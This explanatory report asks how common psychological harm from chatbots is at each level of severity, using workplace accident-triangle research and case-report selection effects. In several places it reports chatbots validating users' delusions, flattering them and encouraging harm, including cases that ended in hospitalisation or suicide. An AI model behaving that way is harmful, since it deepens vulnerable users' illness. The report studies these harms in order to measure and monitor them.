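# How severe is psychological harm from chatbots, how common is each level, and what does monitoring miss?

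## The accident triangle and the kinds of harm it might describe

Chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can talk with a user about almost anything for as long as the user wishes. People use them for work, study, company and comfort. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 percent of users turned to a chatbot for help with their mental health. Families, journalists and clinicians have reported deaths by suicide and episodes of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) after weeks or months of conversations with chatbots.

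Are these deaths and psychotic episodes accompanied by a much larger number of milder harms, such as lost sleep, low mood or dependence? If so, would reducing the milder harms prevent some of the deaths? Answering these questions requires knowing the severity distribution of chatbot harm, meaning how many people suffer harm at each level from slight to fatal, and what causes the harm at each level. The accident triangle, used in industrial safety since 1931, seems to describe both.

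### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

Herbert Heinrich worked in engineering and inspection at the Travelers Insurance Company, an American insurer. In his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 accidents that could each have hurt someone, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. These numbers can be drawn as a triangle, with the major injury at the tip and the harmless accidents at the base. Heinrich concluded that a factory that investigates only its major injuries learns from just one accident in 330. He thought the minor injuries held "the most valuable clues to accident causes".

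Frank Bird, who became director of engineering services at the Insurance Company of North America in 1968, later led a much larger study. According to Professional Safety (2007), it covered 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies, whose 1.75 million employees worked more than three billion hours during the study period. For each serious injury, Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 incidents with no visible harm, a ratio of 1:10:30:600. Heinrich had counted 29 minor injuries for each major one, so the ratio varies, but both men found that less severe events were much more common.

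Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. The safety consultant Manuele (2011) reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* that he tried to find the original research and failed. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book told Manuele that he had worked only from the earlier editions. The fourth edition mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that, at Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody. Firms in the 1920s rarely recorded such accidents.

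### A claim about numbers and a claim about causes

Heinrich's triangle combines a descriptive claim, that mild events outnumber severe ones, with a causal claim, that both arise from the same causes, so reducing the mild ones reduces the severe ones. Safety researchers call the causal claim the common-cause hypothesis. Heinrich changed its wording between editions. In the first, he wrote that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause", a sentence missing from later editions. In the second, he described the accidents as "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involve the same person. Manuele found no explanation for these changes.

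The descriptive claim can be true while the causal claim is false. Colds far outnumber lung cancers, but nobody expects a fall in colds to reduce lung cancer. The causal claim does hold for some workplace hazards. A loose floor tile will make many people stumble, bruise a few and occasionally break someone's wrist, and fixing it prevents all three. Manuele's counterexample is a construction worker who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Under Heinrich's ratio, that worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt. A company with many loose tiles and a few unguarded openings will still record a neat triangle, but fixing every tile would not prevent any of the falls from height. A former safety director of General Motors recalled such a mismatch in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and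 van der Schaaf (2007) found matching causes for accidents and near misses within a single type of incident on Dutch railways.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot harms people in two ways, by encouraging emotional attachment and by confirming false beliefs. In this example, whose figures are invented, attachment causes 9,800 of 10,000 mild harms but only 10 of 100 severe ones, and confirming false beliefs causes the rest.

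| Illustrative case | Mild harms | Severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the chatbot | 10,000 | 100 |
| Developer halves the harm from attachment | 5,100 | 95 |
| Developer halves the harm from confirmed false beliefs | 9,900 | 55 |

Every row has the shape of a triangle. One change nearly halves mild harm but barely reduces severe harm. Another prevents 45 severe cases, but anyone who monitored only mild cases would hardly notice its effect. A developer therefore can't tell which change to make from the shape of the distribution, and somebody has to find out what causes the cases at each level.

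### A severity ladder for psychological harm

The levels need definitions before anyone can count cases at each one. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, offers a model. It rates the possible harm from advice on two separate seven-point scales, one for likelihood and one for severity, which runs from negligible to death or permanent disability. Separate scales matter because advice that will almost never hurt anyone may still kill the rare person it does hurt. The severity scale covers health advice in general, but psychological harm needs finer steps in the middle. The following ladder has five levels.

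1. No effect. A user gets a flattering or mistaken answer, sees it for what it is and moves on.
2. A slight change in mood or habit. Someone starts chatting late in the evening and sleeps a little less, or feels sad for a day after an update alters the personality of a companion chatbot. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts harms from social media comments into types, has a separate category for grief over lost or altered companions.
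3. Lasting dependence or withdrawal from other people. One of the cases in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) is a user with a deep attachment to "Ani", a companion available through the chatbot Grok. When Ani went offline for three days, the user became irritable, lost motivation and slid back into negative thoughts.
4. A disorder that impairs life, such as a depression or a delusion that costs a person sleep, schooling or work. Diel and colleagues describe an analysis of forum posts about teenagers' overreliance on the companion service Character.AI, with accounts of relapse, lost sleep and declining schoolwork. These are accounts on a forum and no clinician diagnosed anyone, so some of them may belong a step lower.
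5. Hospital admission or death. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. He had sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article from a group that includes several psychiatrists.

Some harms can fall at more than one level of severity. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Such grief might pass in a week or keep someone from working for months, so a severity rating has to account for how long the harm lasts as well as how intense it is at its worst.

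Heinrich's "major injury" category was broader than most people would guess. According to Manuele, it included any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and most of these were neither deaths nor fractures. Roughly anything beyond first aid qualified. The equivalent for chatbots would be any harm that sends a person to a doctor, which includes all of the ladder's fourth step and part of the third. Heinrich's ratio therefore doesn't support the claim that there are 29 milder cases for each death.

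### Where the comparison with injury strains

In a factory, it is usually obvious what to count. Heinrich, in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, described cause, accident and injury as "separate and distinct", as when a worker does something unsafe, collides with a fixed object and breaks an arm. The collision has a time and a place, but harm from a chatbot may not. Morrin and colleagues argue that risk often accumulates over days or weeks of dialogue without a single tipping point, through compulsive use, broken sleep, withdrawal from human contact and attention that narrows around the chatbot. They add that a person can deteriorate in this way even if the chatbot never produces an overtly unsafe message.

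Without an accident to count, the base of the triangle has no set unit. The harmless events could be messages, conversations or months of use, and each choice would give a different ratio. Heinrich faced a version of this problem too. His fourth edition suggests a wider base beneath the 300 harmless accidents, with 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to hazards before even one of those accidents.

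A worker with a broken arm also knows about the injury, whereas a person harmed by a chatbot may not. Someone with a delusion believes it is true, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may experience the relationship as the best part of the day. The relationship may even be good for them. Diel and colleagues caution that bonds with chatbots can benefit people, and that researchers risk treating harmless attachment as illness. Morrin and colleagues also note from clinical experience that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

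A broken arm was usually healthy before the accident, but many people who come to harm while using a chatbot were already unwell. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues summarise, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Some of the unhappiness among heavy users therefore probably came before the heavy use. A chatbot may still have contributed to the harm, because an existing illness can get worse. Morrin and colleagues describe a 25-year-old man with previous diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who died after ChatGPT had told him that he should be angry. His death certainly belongs at the most severe level of harm, but it is much harder to establish how much the chatbot contributed, and a count of deaths doesn't record that.

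### Distress, poor answers and attributable harm

Much of the confusion about numbers comes from counting different things as harm. A sign of distress is something in a conversation that suggests a person is unwell, whether or not the chatbot contributed. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million users showed signs of severe distress, though Diel and colleagues, who quote the estimate, warn that nobody outside the company has verified it. Some of those users would have been suicidal even if they had never used the chatbot, and some may have got help from it.

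An inadequate response is one that falls short of what a competent clinician would consider safe. Researchers can measure such responses without involving patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations with invented users who had vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis. The chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought, but no real person received these responses, and a real user might have ignored them.

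Attributable harm is harm that would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the chatbot. Establishing it requires comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. *Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal for monitoring in psychiatry, deliberately makes no assumption about cause and defines its events as unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system. This is a sensible rule for clinicians deciding what to report, as long as nobody reads the total as a count of people harmed by chatbots.

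Signs of distress, inadequate responses and harm can occur separately. A user may confide suicidal thoughts, receive a good answer and come to no harm. Another may lose sleep and friends over months of pleasant conversations that contain nothing to alarm a reader. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants asked for a related separation between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them and the user's circumstances. The ratios in a triangle with a million signs of distress at the base, inadequate responses in the middle and reported deaths at the tip would be meaningless, however persuasive the triangle looked, because its levels would measure different things.

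### Types of harm without rates

The review by Diel and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to sort the field. The team searched five databases, followed up references and settled on 119 articles, from which it distinguishes five groups of harm:

- direct psychiatric harm, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction;
- relational and behavioural harm, such as emotional dependence and social withdrawal;
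- cognitive and educational harm, such as weaker critical thinking or memory;
- safety failures in what chatbots write, such as false information and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests;
- structural risks, such as poor data protection and missing regulation.

Only psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms happen to a person's mind or life, so only they can be ranked by severity. Safety failures and structural risks are conditions that may lead to harm, yet the literature has focused on them. Of the 32 conceptual articles in the review, 13 raise data security, 12 false information and 12 bias, while nine discuss severe cases such as suicide risk and psychosis.

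Diel and colleagues judge from the conceptual literature that the rate of psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms and their impact on users remain "unclear". Empirical studies fill only some of these gaps. Of 29 articles on chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested answers to scripted or simulated queries, and the reviewers note that nobody has quantified the resulting harm. Dependence is the most studied topic, with 36 articles, but most of these report correlations from questionnaires that lack clinical validation. One such questionnaire classed 76 percent of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent. With a share that high, it probably counted a lot of ordinary habit as well as the lasting dependence of the third step.

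The review stopped searching in November 2025, left out studies that focused on benefits, and did not grade the quality of what it included. Its raters disagreed about 78 articles, including 43 where they disagreed about whether the article was mainly about harm. These limits are unlikely to have made the review miss a good estimate of how common the most severe harms are, where the evidence is thinnest. Of the seven articles it found on psychosis, six are conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

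## What workplace data say about the triangle

Researchers who study workplace accidents have far better data than those who study chatbots, because regulators require employers to report deaths and injuries. Researchers can use these records to test whether workplaces with many minor accidents go on to have more deaths, and whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. Both tests are needed because minor accidents could predict deaths without sharing their causes. For example, a large or badly run site may have more accidents of every kind.

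### Minor incidents and later deaths in American mines

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018), researchers at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations and a fifth were coal mines. The federal mine regulator requires every mine to report deaths, injuries that need more than first aid, and certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and fires that burn for over half an hour, even when nobody is hurt. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year.

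For each mine, Yorio and Moore counted one year's incidents by severity and checked whether anyone died there the next year. They used separate years because, if an explosion killed one miner and injured ten, a comparison within the same year would make the injuries look like a predictor of the death. They also tried gaps of less than a year, but found no effect because so few incidents happened in any one month.

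They used logistic regression, a method that relates a count to the odds of an outcome. The odds of a death are the probability that someone dies divided by the probability that nobody does. For each type of incident, the model was:

log(odds of a death in year *t*) = *a* + *b* × (number of incidents in year *t* − 1)

Each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death by e to the power *b*, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means incidents of that type don't help to predict deaths. Because deaths at any one mine are rare, an odds ratio of 2 means each additional incident roughly doubles the probability of a death.

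Yorio and Moore first fitted this model to each of four incident types separately. They then fitted a single model with all four types and the number of hours miners had worked.

| Incident in the earlier year | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
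| Injury beyond first aid, no lost or restricted days | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each type of incident, on its own, predicted later deaths. Disabling injuries had the largest effect and events without injury the smallest, as one would expect if severe incidents are closer to fatal ones. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury would match the effect of one disabling injury. This seems too high, because odds ratios multiply. The odds ratio is 1.08 for an event without injury and 6.63 for a disabling injury. Multiplying 1.08 by itself 25 times gives more than 6.63, so about 25 events would be enough.

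The effects shrank greatly once the model included hours worked and the other types of incident. Hours worked measure exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. A mine with a thousand workers will have more sprains and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if both are equally safe. In the model, hours worked strongly predicted deaths. The two middle types of injury no longer predicted deaths, while disabling injuries and events without injury still did, but much more weakly.

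Mine size doesn't explain everything, however. Yorio and Moore also compared incident rates per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for a hundred people. Mines where someone died the next year had averaged 3.62 injuries with lost or restricted days, compared with 1.70 at other mines. They had also averaged 1.21 events without injury, compared with 0.18.

Events that hurt nobody predicted deaths, while tens of thousands of injuries did not. Yorio and Moore suggest this is because such events have more in common with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do, though they call the idea speculative. About three quarters of the events were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath.

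The raw counts in the table don't form a triangle, because mines recorded more than four times as many injuries with lost or restricted days as events without injury. Harmless events may still have been common. The regulator asked mines to report only certain dangerous ones, so a miner who tripped and got up unhurt would not be counted. The capture rate, the share of real cases that a monitoring channel records, was probably much lower for harmless events than for injuries.

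### Why the measure of severity matters

The two middle rows of the table are in the wrong order for a triangle. An injury that keeps a miner off work should be worse than one that doesn't, but it raised the odds of a later death by 10 percent, compared with 19 percent for an injury with no days lost. Yorio and Moore suspected that the official categories were too coarse, since "days lost" covers both a miner who misses one shift and one who misses six months.

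They therefore regrouped the mines by the total number of workdays that injured miners had lost or spent on restricted duty in a year. Compared with mines that had no such days, the odds of a death in the next year were 2.55 times as high at mines with 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times as high with 17 to 100 days, and 17.34 times as high with more than 100. After they controlled for hours worked, the three odds ratios fell to 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69. The odds in the lowest group were now about the same as at mines with no such days, but in the other two groups they still rose with the number of days, as a triangle would predict.

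A total mixes the number of injuries with their severity, so Yorio and Moore also looked at the average number of days per incident. Mines that averaged one to three days were no more likely to have a later death than mines with none. Mines that averaged more than ten days had 3.20 times the odds, or 1.64 times after controlling for hours. In the official category, the many short absences, which carried no extra risk, had probably diluted the higher risk associated with long ones. Yorio said in NIOSH's *The “safety triangle”* (2018), an interview about the study, that the triangle exists, "but not for all approaches used to define severity levels".

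These cut-off points might work less well in other data, because Yorio and Moore tried various groupings and reported the ones that gave clear differences. But mixing mild and severe cases is a general problem. A chatbot company that files every upset user under "distress" would group people having a bad evening with people in a suicidal crisis, and could miss a real link between distress and later harm.

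Yorio and Moore conclude that a mine that reduces its minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. Their data don't quite support this, because they observed mines with different numbers of incidents and didn't test the effect of reducing minor ones. Poor management could cause both sprains and deaths, in which case better gloves would prevent some injuries but no deaths. Yorio and Moore did not compare the causes of minor and fatal incidents, and they recommend that future studies do. In *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a NIOSH follow-up, less severe incidents again predicted deaths in a later year, with significant caveats.

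### Serious and minor injuries at seven companies

The US rate of workplace deaths fell more slowly than the rate of nonfatal injuries, although one might expect the two to fall together if minor and fatal accidents had the same causes. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015), an article in the journal of the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that over 15 years the nonfatal injury rate in employers' official records fell by 51 percent and the fatality rate by 25.5 percent. Over the last ten of those years, the falls were 34 and 12.5 percent. Some of the gap could come from employers recording fewer minor injuries, since a sprain is much easier to leave out of a log than a death.

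Martin and Black's team collected incidents from 2008 and 2009 at seven multinational companies, with about a million workers in total, to find out what was different about serious accidents. The companies' businesses ranged from food service to shipping and ore mining. Minor injuries outnumbered serious ones, as Heinrich had said, but the ratio varied by company.

The team also read 571 incident accounts and asked whether the same circumstances, if repeated, could realistically kill someone or cause a life-changing injury. On average, 21 percent of cases had this potential, though the share ranged from 10 to 36 percent across companies. A mild or harmless event with this potential is a precursor. Martin and Black give the example of two workers who each broke a foot, one by stepping on a rock in the car park and the other when a forklift drove over it. The two cases look identical in an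 official injury log, but the forklift could have killed someone. Martin and Black propose adding a column to the log to mark such cases.

The team then compared the causes of 55 serious or potentially serious cases with those of 35 cases without that potential. Breakdowns in life-saving policies and programmes accounted for 42 percent of the first group and none of the second. Human factors unrelated to those policies and programmes accounted for 11 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second. In a separate statistical analysis of 457 cases, 126 injuries involved activities such as operating vehicles or working at height, and 114 of these were serious or potentially serious.

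This comparison is partly circular. Companies write life-saving rules for dangerous work, and the reviewers presumably rated many accidents as potentially serious because the work was dangerous. Cases without serious potential were therefore unlikely to involve a breach of those rules. The evidence also varied in quality, with some accounts running to several pages and others to a few sentences. One company had only five serious cases, and another had no system for reporting near misses.

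Martin and Black also deliberately left out two groups of incidents. They excluded ergonomic injuries, such as strains from lifting, which are rarely life-threatening and would probably have lowered the 21 percent. They also excluded fires, explosions and similar disasters that killed several people at once, because the team feared these would bias a study of single deaths. The results therefore can't be used to judge whether minor injuries give any warning of a disaster.

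*The Things That Hurt People* (2024), a later study of construction accidents, dealt with one weakness by having safety experts judge the causes of 38 incidents without knowing whether each had ended in a serious injury, a minor injury or a narrow escape. Of the seven possible causes they looked for, two were much more common in serious injuries than in minor ones. A safeguard that works even when someone makes a mistake was missing in all 13 serious cases but in only one of the 13 minor ones, and a work plan was missing or ignored in 92 percent of serious cases compared with 23 percent of minor ones. Workers had grown too comfortable with a risk about equally often in both groups.

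The experts found no significant differences between the serious injuries and the 12 narrow escapes. This is weak evidence that the two have the same causes, and so that companies can learn about serious accidents from precursors. With groups this small, a test could easily miss real differences. The groups were also certain to match on missing safeguards, because the researchers had defined a narrow escape as an incident with high energy and no such safeguard.

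### The case for shared causes

Some researchers still defend the common-cause hypothesis and argue that most of its critics have tested a different claim. In a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) reviewed the earlier research and concluded that many studies had confused ratios with causes. An unstable ratio between minor and serious accidents doesn't show that their causes differ, because the outcome may depend on circumstances unrelated to the cause. A distracted train driver who passes a red signal does no harm if the track layout keeps other trains away, but the same lapse at a junction could kill many people.

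Wright made a similar reply to an argument from national trends. The triangle's proponents had abandoned the common-cause hypothesis in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which had Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors. One of their reasons was that over 40 years the frequency of injuries had fallen by 80 percent, but the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by only 67 percent. Wright thought such large falls in both looked more like evidence for a connection than against it. The same could be said of the 51 and 25.5 percent falls that Martin and Black cite, although two rates can also fall together for separate reasons.

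To test the hypothesis directly, Wright took 240 incidents from one British railway company, of which 17 had caused death or injury, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She coded each for 21 possible causes, such as inattention, fatigue or poor maintenance, and compared each cause's share of all causes at each level of severity. Only three differed significantly: errors from lack of knowledge, training, and procedures. All three made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses. Wright called the result qualified support for the hypothesis. Yorio and Moore cite a later article by her and Tjerk van der Schaaf as also finding consistent causes, and the study of Dutch railways by Wright and colleagues had similar results.

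Seventeen cases of death or injury are too few to reveal anything but large differences, so the other 18 causes may not match as closely as they seem to. The three differences that appeared fit the other evidence. Missing or ignored procedures were more common in serious cases at Martin and Black's seven companies and on the construction sites, which makes it less likely that chance produced all of these results.

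Another defence is that Heinrich's later wording covered only accidents of the same kind, so severe electric shocks should be compared with milder ones. Petersen and Roos pointed out that electricity causes 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any temporary disabilities. On this reading, critics who make that point are refuting a claim Heinrich no longer held. The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whose work Wright describes, proposed replacing the single triangle with a separate one for each type of event. He had found that almost all injuries with lost time at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs, and making those activities safer would not be expected to prevent a chemical leak.

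This defence saves the hypothesis by making it much narrower. A manager who has only a total of all minor injuries can't use the narrower version, because the total combines many different triangles. Even within one type of hazard, the match may be imperfect. According to *The Things That Hurt People*, Bellamy (2015) studied failures of safety barriers in the Netherlands and found that every cause of a fatal accident also appeared among nonfatal ones, but in different proportions. Ventilation had failed in 36 percent of fatal explosions and 13 percent of nonfatal ones. Both sides could cite this result, because the causes are the same but repairing ventilation would prevent a larger share of the deaths than of the injuries.

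### Two kinds of minor event

Much of the disagreement comes from adding together minor events with very different chances of becoming serious. Suppose a company has 10,000 minor events a year, with all figures here invented for illustration. Of these, 9,000 are back strains, which never turn into anything worse, and 1,000 are slips on ladders, one in a hundred of which leads to a serious fall. The expected number of serious events is:

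9,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The company buys lifting equipment, which reduces back strains by 60 percent, from 9,000 to 3,600. Its total of minor events falls by 54 percent, from 10,000 to 4,600, but it still has 10 serious falls a year. The ratio of minor to serious events has changed from 1,000:1 to 460:1, although nobody is in more danger than before. If the company had instead secured its ladders and reduced slips by 60 percent, the total would have fallen by 6 percent, to 9,400, but serious falls would have dropped from 10 to 4.

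The example also explains how minor events can predict serious ones without causing them or sharing their causes. If the company has a large site and a small one, the large site will have more back strains and more falls from ladders. Back strains will therefore predict serious falls across the sites, much as minor injuries predicted deaths in the mines before Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked.

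To separate slips from strains, somebody has to judge which minor events could have become serious, which is difficult. Martin and Black's reviewers agreed in more than 90 percent of cases once they had a fixed set of decision rules. Ratings were less reliable in the British railway reporting system that Wright used. Staff rated a third of the incidents they reported as potentially fatal, perhaps because they wanted managers to take their reports seriously or had imagined the worst possible case. A rating scale for the system's administrators was also unreliable.

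### When the triangle can guide prevention

A count of minor events can help prevent serious ones if the events are similar. Mine operators can learn about deaths from roof falls by studying roof falls that hurt nobody, but they will learn little from a total that also includes cut fingers. For chatbots, the equivalent would be comparing mild and severe cases of one type of harm, such as delusions that a chatbot confirmed, rather than adding up all complaints.

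Similar events must also share causes that somebody can change, and checking this requires investigating both minor and serious cases. Wright warns that investigators usually examine serious accidents in more depth and so find more causes for them. A fair comparison would examine both equally closely and, as in the construction study, hide the outcome from the people who judge the causes. Better evidence would come from removing a suspected cause and seeing whether minor and serious events both become rarer. Data from mines and railways can't show whether mild and severe chatbot harms share causes.

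The severity scale has to stay the same from year to year, and its categories must be narrow enough to separate harm that makes someone miss a shift from harm that ends their career. Otherwise, a change in how people classify cases could look like a change in safety. Researchers should also choose the categories before they see which ones predict deaths.

Finally, comparisons of minor and serious events have to account for exposure, for instance by dividing both counts by hours worked. For chatbots, exposure could be the number of users, conversations or hours of use. If a chatbot's users double in a year, mild and severe harms may both double, even if nothing else links them.

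## How case reports and incident databases select the worst outcomes

Yorio and Moore could count rock falls that hurt nobody because American mines have to report them. There is no such requirement for most psychological harm from chatbots, so the public hears of a case only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with a chatbot and tells a doctor, journalist, lawyer or support group. Severe, sudden and visible cases are much more likely to meet these conditions.

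### From a person to the public record

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to personal matters. Within eight weeks he had developed a severe manic episode. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, behaved more and more erratically and entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

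Three things helped this case reach the medical literature: the man's behaviour was hard to miss, hospital staff took down his history, and a researcher who studies chatbots wrote it up. If he had instead slept badly for eight weeks, avoided his friends and handed in a worse thesis, he would probably have blamed the stress of writing it, and no doctor would have heard about his problems.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

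Any of these filters can exclude mild psychological harm. A hospital admission has a date and witnesses, but dependence can build up for a year before even the user sees it as a problem. After a death, relatives may search the person's phone and find months of conversations, but tiredness alone wouldn't prompt that search. Clinicians also have no diagnosis to record for some harms. In their viewpoint article, Morrin and colleagues mention users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences, which can be profoundly destabilising although medicine doesn't recognise them as mental illness.

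Even in severe cases, the link to a chatbot can be hard to judge. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. It advises clinicians to ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, which suggests that many don't yet ask.

Journalists and courts then choose among the cases that reach them. A wrongful-death suit requires a death, and few lawyers would take a case over a milder harm such as lost sleep. People who compile published cases select again. The psychiatrist Frances and the student Ramos searched journals and news with phrases such as "mental health harms from chatbots" for their Psychiatric Times commentary, *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025). They collected examples from about 30 chatbots. Some involve real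 people, such as a teenager whose mother is suing Character.AI over his death, and others come from stress tests, including one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old. Such a search can show that something has happened but not how often, because it leaves out conversations in which nothing went wrong.

A case reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so its chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe case has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and a mild case has a 50 percent chance. Then 53 percent of severe cases (0.9⁶) reach the database, but only 1.6 percent of mild ones (0.5⁶) do.

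### How selection can turn the triangle upside down

Together, the filters determine the capture rate, which links what happened to what the public can see:

records at a level = true cases at that level × capture rate at that level

The following figures are invented to show what happens when the capture rate rises steeply with severity.

| Illustrative level | True cases | Capture rate | Records | True cases per record |
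|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Moderate | 50,000 | 0.05% | 25 | 2,000 |
| Severe | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5 |

In this example, there are 2,000 mild cases for each severe one, but the records contain ten severe cases for each mild one. A reader of the records would conclude that chatbots cause severe harm far more often than mild harm.

The same 135 records could also come from a very different number of cases. If the capture rate were 20 percent at every level, there would be only 50 mild cases, 125 moderate ones and 500 severe ones. Nobody can tell from the records alone which set of capture rates is correct. Dividing the number of records at each level by its capture rate would give the true number of cases, but when the rate is tiny, a small error in it can change the estimate greatly. If the rate for mild cases were 0.002 percent instead of 0.001 percent,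 the ten records would represent 500,000 people, not a million.

Changes in incident counts over time are just as hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these counts depend on how widely people use a system, how often it does harm per use and how readily people report the harm.

### What relatives notice and what users notice

The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts of harm through a form on its website, including some from people who would never appear in a court file. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the accounts it gathered between August 2025 and February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They removed duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 of 137 first-hand accounts and 90 of 100 second-hand accounts. Parents, siblings and other close relatives wrote 40 of the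 remaining second-hand accounts, and partners wrote 27.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1 percent), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people had been hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily, and 31 had lost a job. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described another person's death by suicide.

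More than a fifth of the people in these accounts had gone to hospital, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share among everyone harmed by a chatbot. The accounts cover only cases in which the person or a relative believed a chatbot had caused harm, found the support group and filled in a form. Morrin and colleagues call the results "preliminary signal detection" and say the findings do not show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it. The group's chief executive co-authored the paper, though the researchers coded and analysed the accounts independently.

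The accounts differ greatly depending on who wrote them.

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected first onset of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
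| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives and partners mostly described what they could see, such as withdrawal and the end of a relationship. Users more often described lost sleep, compulsive use and what the chatbot had written. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight are less likely to recognise or report their own delusions, and that second-hand accounts may concern more severe or conspicuous cases. The deaths fit the second explanation, but hospital admissions hardly differed between the groups, so greater severity probably doesn't account for most of the gap.

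The form probably also skewed reports towards severe outcomes. Relatives and friends had to answer a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves. They could also tick types of harm on a list that included hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, death, divorce and loss of a home. Anxiety and isolation were about the mildest options. Anyone worried about poor sleep or low mood had to choose "other" or write it in.

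Severe outcomes were also easier to code. The raters agreed about every death by suicide, but about the presence of delusions in only 70.8 percent of accounts. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 1.00 for death by suicide, 0.52 for delusions and 0.35 for whether the person was developing a mental illness for the first time. The headline figure of 55.1 percent therefore depends on a judgement about which trained raters often disagreed. Morrin and colleagues think they disagreed because short accounts written afterwards didn't always show how firmly someone had held a belief.

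### What psychiatrists write down

Hospital records should be less selective than a support group's form, because they include patients whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot. In a study summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard's group searched 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, covering nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found matches in 181 notes on 126 patients.

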